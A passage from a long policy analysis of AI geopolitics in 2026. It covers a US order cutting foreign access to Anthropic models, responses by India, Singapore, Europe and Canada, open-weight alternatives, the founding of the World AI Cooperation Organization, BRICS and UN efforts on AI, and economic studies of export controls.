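The order was also poorly targeted if it was meant for China, because Anthropic already barred Chinese users. In September 2025 Anthropic extended that ban to companies more than half owned by entities in China or other unsupported countries, wherever the companies operated. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore lost access because of its owner, much as it would have under the American chip rules. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024.

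Some users got around these company limits. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' abilities. The June order also closed that route for 18 days, but its main new effect was on customers in countries such as Britain, India and Japan, who had been using the models legally.

The order gave Washington leverage over American companies. Anthropic made the concessions, and Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Washington did not use the cutoff to bargain with foreign governments, but those governments learned how suddenly they could lose access.

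### What governments did next

India first responded through diplomacy. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its IT ministry, asked for an explanation at the Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June. American officials told him that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners", according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*. The cutoff had applied to India even though it had joined Pax Silica four months before the summit.

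The ministry also began testing critical government software with other models, which Krishnan described as 60–70% as capable as Mythos, while it continued to ask for Mythos. Free Press Journal reported that the government had asked its policy institute, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. A larger idea, a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, was still a proposal when The Next Web described it in *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

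Singapore reacted more calmly. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 7 July that advanced research and cybersecurity need frontier models but make up a small part of demand, and that capable models were already available for most other uses. The ministry promised to deal with several providers rather than build a national rival.

European politicians called the order a "kill switch" and a wake-up call. France cited the order when it replaced the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

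The European Union's largest step came on 30 July, when it invited bids to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It offered €10 billion ($11.4 billion) of public money and hoped investors would add another €20 billion (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). But only about €1 billion had been committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and the chips will be American.

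The budget also looks tight. The full €30 billion comes to about $49,000 for each of the 700,000 chips, and an Nvidia B300 costs about $40,000 before buildings, networks or power. If all seven sites open with chips of that class, they will have the computing power of about 1.75 million H100s, less than 8% of the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026.

The EU's seven planned AI gigafactories should start work by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That may be late, since Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported that on 30 November an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the two countries.

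More European announcements followed in the autumn:

- On 17 September, Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, reported that 19 EU countries planned a joint industrial AI project worth over €10 billion.
- On 25 November, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a broader investment plan.
- On 2 December, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing capacity with private money to set up a research laboratory.

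These sums may overlap, so they can't be added up. The new laboratory is small compared with its American rivals. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. That is €160 million a year, enough to buy about 4,500 B300s if the laboratory spent it on nothing else, though it will also get public computing time. The laboratory is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

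On 29 October, Canada promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion) in an existing company, Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells models to businesses and governments (Chang, *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, 2026). The government will pay in stages, and Cohere must commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). That sum would buy at most about 30,000 Nvidia B300 chips. Nvidia is also investing in Cohere, so the project reduces Canada's dependence on American models more than on American chips.

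Most of these programmes predate the June order. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, and India started a national AI programme in 2024. Cohere announced its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha in April 2026, two months before the cutoff (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The order probably made the spending easier to defend and may have brought some of it forward. The clearest direct effects, India's software testing and France's change of supplier, are smaller.

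### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that wants protection from a cutoff can run an open-weight model on its own servers instead of training one. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM series. Gupta reported that Indian companies increasingly considered GLM-5.2 and Qwen after the June order. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said American companies were also rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models.

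Developers outside China were already using Chinese models heavily. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, has few Chinese users. In one week of February 2026, its customers ran about 4.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) through Chinese models and 2.9 trillion through American ones, according to Chinese press tallies. These figures overstate the Chinese share of the market, since OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around on price, while large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

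Microsoft's broader estimates, published in January 2026 and based on use in 2025, put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. DeepSeek was also two to four times as common in Africa as in other regions. However, many of these people probably use DeepSeek's own app, which runs on Chinese servers and so could also be cut off from abroad. To avoid that risk, they would have to run the model on their own hardware.

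Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and nearly all the leading American ones were closed, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the same. A seven-month lag matters little for translating letters or summarising files, but a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a newer model can find flaws that the defender's model misses.

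A state that gives up American models may still need American chips to run open-weight models instead. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's original Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so even one copy of the model needs at least two chips, and running it for a whole civil service takes many more.

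The user also has to handle tasks such as fixing faults, adding safeguards and keeping the servers running, which a hosted provider would otherwise do. A successor model isn't guaranteed either. Alibaba kept its largest model of 2025 closed, and the chip shortage in China could delay new releases from its competitors.

In the leverage formula, open-weight models raise the outside option, O, for most everyday work, so a club can demand little in return for access to a chatbot. Its leverage comes from the newest capabilities, and may not last long. When Anthropic introduced the first version of Mythos in April, the company suggested that similarly capable models would be widely available within 18 months.

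But a cutoff can also reduce future demand for the club's models. Gupta's sources say companies that move to another model are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to test performance, retrain and get regulatory approval again.

### Whether sovereign AI is worth the money

Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnerships with the United States, Simanjuntak reports. The economic case for relying on partnerships is good, because training a frontier model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. A country that trains one for itself pays far more per user, and its model will probably be worse.

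The European Commission counters that dependence carries risks too. According to McNeil, it warned in a June report to the European Parliament that relying on foreign cloud and AI providers exposes data to other governments and puts the continuity of services at risk. The United States cut off foreign access to two AI models that same month, which made the risk to services much less hypothetical.

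The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of spending. In an invented example, a cutoff would cost a country $20 billion if it had no backup, $8 billion if it could run open-weight models on its own servers, and $5 billion if it also had its own frontier model. If the country expects one cutoff in ten years, it could justify spending up to $1.2 billion a year on the servers. The frontier model would save only another $0.3 billion a year on average, far less than it costs to keep one up to date.

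On these numbers, Helberg is right about national frontier models but wrong about domestic computing power. The case for a national model is stronger if Chinese developers stop releasing their best models, or if a government does not trust Chinese models with sensitive systems. Countries can also share the cost of one, as the seven founders of the European laboratory plan to do.

Washington could weaken the case for both by making its supply more predictable. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the same treatment as an ally, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. By July, India had received an oral assurance from the US government, which had kept the right to cut off the same models again.

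## July 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization, and what BRICS does on AI

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after foreign customers regained access to Fable, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the June cutoff did not cause this, though it may have helped. WAICO is the closest thing yet to a formal counter-coalition in AI. BRICS, an older group, also has an AI agenda and might have served the same purpose, but it includes India as well as China and Russia, and its members agree on much less.

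### How a Chinese proposal became a treaty

China's case goes back to 18 October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. In a short list of principles, Xi argued that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and that nobody should form exclusive groups or use a technological monopoly to hold others back. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before, ending sales of the A800 and H800 to China. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the first controls were already a year old, and the complaint about exclusive groups was plainly about those controls.

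For a while China pursued the same aims through the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution co-sponsored by more than 140 states on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. But the resolution required nothing of its supporters and came with no staff or budget. China would also have had to share control of any resulting UN programme with the United States and its allies.

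Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented the organisation as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had promised in its AI Action Plan to export American chips, models and software to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

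Xi presented the proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, two days after agreeing a truce with President Trump over tariffs and rare earths. Trump had already gone home. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), this was the first time China's top leader had put the proposal to a summit of this kind. Xi spoke of cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

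No country formally announced it would join until the signing in Shanghai, as TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) noted. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, and China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members.

A signature is mostly a statement of intent, and a state binds itself later by ratifying or accepting the agreement under its own law. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) printed in full, is one sentence long and contains none of the agreement's terms. Russia followed on 18 November, when its prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, according to the state broadcaster Vesti's *Принято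 соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Other founders may take much longer. Brazil's constitution, for example, requires Congress to approve treaties, which often takes years.

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, praised China for acting as fast as it could by ratifying in less than four months. But when China founded another treaty body in May 2025, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, it ratified the agreement only four weeks after the signing. That organisation opened in October 2025.

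### What is known of the agreement

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders say they aim to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. They also undertake to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not a UN body, as Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* pointed out.

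The state broadcaster CCTV gave a fuller account of the contents in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), reporting provisions on the organisation's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others and is not supposed to constrain its AI development unnecessarily. Members are to treat each other as sovereign equals and settle matters by consultation.

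WAICO members are free to cooperate with others, which allows Kazakhstan to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Washington supplied the Emirati company G42 on much stricter terms, requiring it to give up Chinese hardware. But China does not yet provide anything through WAICO that would justify such a condition.

CCTV did not explain how WAICO's members will vote, which organs they will create, who will pay or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. According to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific, the founding announcement also left out how WAICO will make decisions, fund its work or turn principles into standards for its members.

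Voting rules matter a great deal in a body with one very large member. "Sovereign equality" suggests one vote for each state but doesn't guarantee it. China also hosts the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes depend mainly on how much capital each member has put in. China holds about 26% of the votes there and can block the biggest decisions alone, because they need 75%.

Even if members had equal votes, China's money would give it the most influence. China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget, Russia about 2% and Brazil about 1.4%, while the other known signatories of the WAICO agreement each pay less than 1%. If the founders divided WAICO's costs in the same proportions, China would pay roughly three-quarters. A secretariat that gets most of its income from its host government is usually reluctant to upset that government.

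Under the Russian decree, the foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government that Russia has accepted, so China is probably the depositary, the state that keeps the original treaty and collects the ratifications. The mediation body in Hong Kong needed only three ratifications to come into existence. If WAICO's founders chose a similar number, it could exist in law very soon, long before most of them have ratified.

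WAICO was not yet operating in November 2026. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China would keep working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Its known results so far are legal steps, namely the signatures, China's ratification and Russia's acceptance.

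### Who signed and who stayed out

Of the 38 founders, published accounts make it possible to place 37 by region and to name 22.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Founders named in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 | 3 | Brunei, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
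| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | 1 | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 22 |

TNW accounted for 28 founders, and the first column assumes that the one missing is China. Three of the Central Asian names come from RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a group of post-Soviet communications ministries, and its notice lists six of its members among the founders.

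The United States, Japan and the countries of the European Union stayed out. In South-east Asia, at least four of ASEAN's eleven members signed. Among BRICS members, Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia signed, but India and the United Arab Emirates did not. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, the African members of BRICS, may or may not be among the ten African founders.

Many more governments sent representatives to the conference than joined the organisation. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and the gap remains even if a good number of those were organisations. The governments that did not sign may have been waiting to see the budget and the voting rules, or may have had no authority to sign that week.

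The signatories showed different levels of enthusiasm. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the conference and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows that Brazil sent Esther Dweck, the minister in charge of public administration. Among the later signatories, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Vietnam had the acting head of its Beijing embassy sign, according to Fudan University. Vietnam may have wanted to join without drawing attention, though embassies also sign treaties for many routine reasons.

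### What WAICO offers and what its members still lack

According to CCTV, WAICO's first priority is to help members build their own AI abilities through training, exchanges between officials, technical cooperation and joint research. It is also meant to match countries that need something with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN's work on AI governance.

Training is probably the most useful part for a small country. An open-weight model is of little use to a health ministry that has nobody to install it, adapt it to the local language and keep it secure. Ten good engineers could do that work for far less than the cost of a data centre. But China was already training foreign officials before WAICO existed, and an Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said it had been "making inroads" with South-east Asian countries in this way. To make a difference, WAICO would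 have to add money or places beyond what China already offers.

Open models give members even less of an advantage, because anyone can download them. India stayed out of WAICO and can run Alibaba's Qwen as freely as Laos can. Unlike the American-led clubs, WAICO has nothing valuable to withhold from non-members, so it has little leverage over anyone, but a government that joins doesn't have to worry about being thrown out.

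The published aims do not commit China to supplying chips. If, for illustration, China gave each of the other 37 founders 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, it would need 37,000 chips, about 2.5% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. They would cost about $1.4 billion at the September price and together have the computing power of some 18,500 H100s. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 alone to buy about five times that much computing power.

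China could make a gift of that size, and it would give most of the recipients by far the largest AI cluster they have ever had. It would also annoy Chinese developers, who already wait more than a year for the latest chips. Until Chinese memory makers can produce much more, Beijing has to choose between equipping its own companies and its partner countries, and it has strong reasons to put its companies first.

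WAICO might eventually do more through technical standards. RCC lists harmonising standards and making different systems work together among its main functions. If 38 governments agreed on common formats and required them in public contracts, software companies would have a reason to support Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. A ministry could then change suppliers more cheaply, which would reduce American leverage.

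This would be slow and might well fail. The standards bodies in Geneva already do such work with the companies that make the chips, and few American technology companies came to the Shanghai conference. The promise not to constrain members also implies that WAICO's standards will be voluntary. Software companies follow large markets, and the 38 governments are not yet one because, apart from China's, they buy few AI systems between them.

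Members can take part in the discussions. According to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific, membership could give Indonesian officials access to talks on technical standards and training, but it does not change what companies operating in Indonesia have to do. Those duties depend on two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap, which the government was still completing when it signed.

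### What BRICS does on AI

BRICS has been discussing AI since before WAICO existed. In August 2023 its leaders agreed to set up an AI study group. In July 2024 China opened a China–BRICS AI centre in Beijing for training, research and business contacts. The centre is more a Chinese institution with partners than a joint one.

The main BRICS text on AI is a statement on its global governance, which the leaders adopted at their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. They wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, and stressed each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws. They supported open-source development and fair competition, and called for protection of personal data and copyright. Copyright was of particular interest to Brazil, which held the chair and whose Congress was considering an AI bill that would make developers pay for the works used in training.

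The leaders created no new body in Rio and committed no money. Li Qiang represented China there in Xi's absence and proposed WAICO twenty days later. China must have prepared the proposal before Rio, so the weak result there can't have prompted it. But Beijing knew that BRICS members decide by consensus. India could have blocked a Chinese-hosted AI organisation inside BRICS or insisted on sharing control of it, but it could not stop China from founding one outside.

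This is close to the pattern Morse and Keohane described, except that India's veto within BRICS may have mattered as much as any American one.

Russia has its own project, the AI Alliance Network, which President Putin announced in December 2024. It links national AI associations and development institutions from BRICS countries and elsewhere, and is meant to promote joint research, work on regulation and help members sell AI products in each other's markets. The network gives Russia a role in which it doesn't have to follow China, but it doesn't solve Russia's main problem, a shortage of chips. The United States and its allies cut off sales of advanced chips after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and software associations in countries such as Brazil or Serbia can't supply them.

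The New Development Bank in Shanghai is the only BRICS institution with substantial funds. It has an authorised capital of $100 billion and lends mainly for infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded it with equal shares and equal votes. The bank could finance a data centre, but the borrower would still have to obtain chips and might need an American licence for them. The bank also depends on Western finance. It froze new business in Russia in March 2022 because it raises much of its money from international investors and could not risk losing them.

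| Body | Money | Staff | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | No amount in the founding announcement | Not yet operating in November 2026 | Plans for training, matchmaking and standards |
| BRICS leaders' meetings | No common budget | No permanent secretariat | Statement of July 2025 |
| China–BRICS AI centre | Chinese | Chinese | Training, research and business contacts |
| AI Alliance Network | Mostly up to its members | Mostly up to its members | Joint research and help with market access |
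| New Development Bank | $100 billion authorised capital | Permanent staff in Shanghai and regional offices | Can lend for digital infrastructure |

### Why India and China limit what BRICS can do

Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in June 2020, and at least 20 Indian soldiers died. India banned TikTok two weeks later. Relations have improved somewhat since late 2024, but India still wouldn't put government data in a computing centre that China supplies and maintains. A joint BRICS model or data centre would raise this issue immediately.

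India also shares other countries' complaint against China. In the session on AI at the Rio summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged members to secure supply chains for critical minerals and technology, and to ensure that no country used them as a weapon. He did not name a country, but China had restricted magnet exports three months earlier, and Indian car makers were running short. India depends on supplies that China can restrict, even though both belong to BRICS, and on others that the United States can restrict.

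The two countries also compete to speak for the developing world. India took over the BRICS chair in January 2026, but its largest AI event of the year was its own summit in New Delhi that February. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in the same week. As BRICS chair, India could set the agenda, but it could hardly unite the group against a partnership it had just joined.

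Pakistan is a further obstacle to India joining WAICO. It is a founding member of the organization and a close partner of China, and it fought a four-day conflict with India in May 2025. India has a say over who enters BRICS, and Pakistan is not a member. India would have no such control over WAICO's membership, which China says is open to every state.

The other members have quarrels too. Iran and the United Arab Emirates claim the same three islands in the Gulf. In April 2025 the BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because Egypt and Ethiopia would not accept the wording on which African countries should get permanent seats on the UN Security Council. That dispute, which was unrelated to AI, held up the rest of the statement.

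American export rules make practical cooperation even harder. The United Arab Emirates has more advanced chips than most BRICS members, but it obtained them by promising Washington to keep them secure. It can't lend them to Russian or Iranian developers without putting its next delivery at risk. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would also cover a shared BRICS data centre with American chips, because Chinese and Russian companies would use it. The centre's operators would have to keep it very small, exclude several of the group's most important members, or ask the United States for permission.

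The remaining option is a centre with Huawei's chips, which China could build, but India would probably refuse to use it and the UAE would have to justify its involvement to the United States. So the members mostly agree on principles and on the UN's role, roughly as they did in Rio.

### The UN as a third forum

Many governments want a say in AI governance without joining anything led by Washington or Beijing. The UN General Assembly created two forums for them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and set the terms of both in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

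The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and review research on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The panel is meant to give governments an assessment that does not come from an AI company or a rival state. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel produced a preliminary report in July. In the report's summary (2026), the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and says AI could bring enormous benefits if countries introduce it thoughtfully.

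The dialogue, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, was first held in Geneva in the week before the Shanghai signing. According to TNW, American officials argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials offered their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

Neither forum can supply chips or order anyone to sell them. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global AI fund of $3 billion to help developing countries. If governments gave the full amount, it would buy 75,000 Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The UN forums are better suited to states that mainly lack information and a voice than to states that lack computing power, which have to look for it elsewhere.

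### A bloc, or a body for those left out

The case for seeing WAICO as a bloc starts with China, which proposed it, hosts it, ratified it first and will presumably pay for most of it. Li Qiang made the proposal while the United States was planning to export its technology to allies and push back against Chinese influence. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, all under American sanctions, and none of the main American allies. Russian officials treat AI as another area of partnership with China, as Vesti reported when Russia accepted the agreement.

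Rich countries have written most of the rules on AI so far. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, took part in none. Economic Daily, a Chinese government newspaper, makes the same complaint, and it is right on this point. Analysts cited by TNW also see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks.

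China says any state may join, and members keep their other partnerships. Several founders have good relations with the United States, or at least try hard to. Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan seem unlikely recruits to a bloc against the United States, since Indonesia is discussing Pax Silica and Kazakhstan already belongs to it.

Guterres's attendance weakly supports the second reading. Xinhua reported that at the conference he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies. He had said similar things for years in support of the UN's own forums. A secretary-general attends many ceremonies, and he could attend this one without judging how WAICO would be run. Attending also made it easier to hold China to its promise that WAICO would support the UN and not compete with it.

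There is also some tension in China's argument. Economic Daily blames fragmentation for the weakness of AI governance, but Entrepreneur Asia Pacific observed that WAICO adds another institution to an already fragmented debate. Beijing could reply that existing institutions exclude most countries. That is true of the G7 but not of the UN, where every country already has a seat and China's own resolution passed easily.

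On the evidence so far, WAICO is an open organisation with a dominant sponsor rather than a bloc. It doesn't require loyalty from its members or give them anything that outsiders can't have. Many founders probably joined because membership required almost nothing of them, just as signing the Pax Silica Declaration required very little of its members.

Either reading could still prove right, depending on decisions the members have yet to make or publish. If each state has one vote, people from several countries run the secretariat, and the training covers American and European systems as well as Chinese ones, the organisation will look much as its founders describe it. It would become closer to a bloc if China reserved scarce chips or cheap loans for members, or used the standards work to favour its own suppliers. China has few chips to reserve now, but Huawei's output should grow considerably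 from 2028, and the agreement will probably be in force by then.

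## Studies of whether exclusion gains leverage or speeds up rivals

Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry and courting developing countries well before October 2022, so counting Huawei chips or WAICO signatures doesn't measure the effect of exclusion. That effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the chips had stayed on sale. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, so they estimate it from firms, products or countries that the controls didn't cover.

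### What the controls cost American suppliers

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. These suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. Their shares lost about $130 billion more than general market movements would explain, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

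The study covers export controls in general and provides more evidence about the club than about China. Share prices also reflect what investors expected at the time, and Nvidia has since gained trillions of dollars in value while losing most of its Chinese sales.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by Trelysa Long, goes further and argues that losing China should eventually make American chips worse, because chipmakers pay for research out of sales. This projection comes from a model and depends on nobody else buying the chips. Nvidia's sales to other customers have more than replaced its lost sales in China. The argument fits toolmakers better, since Applied Materials and Lam Research each earned more than a third of their revenue in China in their 2024 financial years.

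The earlier controls may not even have reduced trade much. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled items to detailed US trade codes and compared exports to China with exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. They did not find the effect they expected. One possible reason is that a licence requirement changes little if officials grant most licences. Their data end before the much stricter rules of October 2022.

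### How Chinese firms responded to the controls of 2007

The closest thing to an experiment dates from June 2007, fifteen years before the AI chip controls, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened licensing for civilian goods that could help China's military. Its draft had listed 77 types of product, but it dropped 18 of them after a public consultation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had been importing the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

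| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

So the controls worked in the narrow sense, and other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected firms then did more research and kept filing more patents for at least six years. Many of those patents were unrelated to the controlled goods. Private companies drove the increase, which makes it harder to attribute it entirely to state planning.

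Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, but from a low base. Applications rose from about two a year for every hundred firms to about nine.

The increase in research spending is the least certain result. It was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, although the patent results held. They also had to reconstruct who supplied whom from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some of those suppliers may have entered the business only because of the controls.

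The choice of dropped products is a bigger worry. BIS looked mainly at military usefulness, so the controlled goods had more military use than the dropped ones. In early 2006 Beijing had launched a fifteen-year plan for "indigenous innovation". If the plan favoured fields with military uses, the affected firms would have pulled ahead even without the controls. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this before 2007, but the plan was only a year old and its effects might not have shown up yet.

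The study supports the view that exclusion prompts rivals to try harder, but it doesn't show that they caught up. The affected firms sold slightly less than the others, and few of them can have faced a problem as hard as replacing an ASML lithography machine.

Liu and colleagues cite older cases with similar results. The economist Réka Juhász found that when a blockade kept British yarn out of France during the Napoleonic Wars, French firms took up mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects. Another study found that sanctioned Russian companies did better after 2014 because the government subsidised them. Exclusion can thus help a firm by changing what its government does, even if the firm itself hardly responds.

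### What patents and code can show

Three more recent papers look at knowledge rather than goods. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, the 2025 study of patent filings, compares technologies that US restrictions cover with technologies they don't cover. American applicants' filings in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, while Chinese applicants' filings showed no significant decline. The fall may not mean that less knowledge reached China, because companies file patents there to protect sales and have less reason to file if they can't sell. Chinese engineers can still read the patents those companies file elsewhere.

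*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces scientific phrases in Chinese patents to the research papers that used them, and to the countries where the researchers worked. It challenges the assumption that Chinese inventors depend on American science. However, it measures a trend over time without a comparison group of inventors unaffected by the restrictions, so it can't show whether the restrictions contributed to that trend.

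*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) includes a study of GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The study counts how often programmers made their own copies of projects in the weeks around four US policy dates, and compares language-model projects with others. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 export controls, and DeepSeek released its V3 model about three weeks after those of December 2024. Either release would have drawn programmers to language-model projects regardless of US policy. The paper also infers users' locations from their working hours, which can't distinguish Beijing from Singapore or Perth because they share a time zone.

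### What a fair test for AI chips would need

A better test would compare a controlled type of chip with an uncontrolled one inside China. High-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory are one possible pair, and AI processors and the simpler chips in cars are another. If C is Chinese suppliers' share of domestic sales of the controlled type, and U is the same for the uncontrolled type, then

effect = (C after − C before) − (U after − U before).

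In an invented example, C rises from 10% to 50% while U rises from 20% to 45%. The comparison attributes 25 percentage points of C's rise to the general growth of Chinese chipmaking and the remaining 15 to the controls. Looking at C alone would credit the controls with all 40.

Even this would probably exaggerate the effect for AI processors, because the boom in demand after ChatGPT hardly affected car chips. Google's own AI chips have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), even though no government has stopped Google from buying Nvidia's. Like Google, large Chinese companies had reason to avoid Nvidia's prices, and Alibaba and Baidu were designing AI chips before 2022.

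The two types of chip also compete for the same factories and engineers. If SMIC moves its best engineers from car chips to AI processors, U falls and the estimated effect rises, even though China as a whole has gained nothing. American controls on chipmaking tools also affect both types.

Market share is also a poor measure of progress, since Huawei's share rises automatically when Nvidia leaves. Yield or performance for a given price would be better measures. Chinese companies keep those figures secret, which may be why nobody seems to have tested this properly.

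### Shares of the world's AI computing power

The available totals of AI computing power show whether China is gaining on the United States, but they have no comparison group. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters, and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead, and reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

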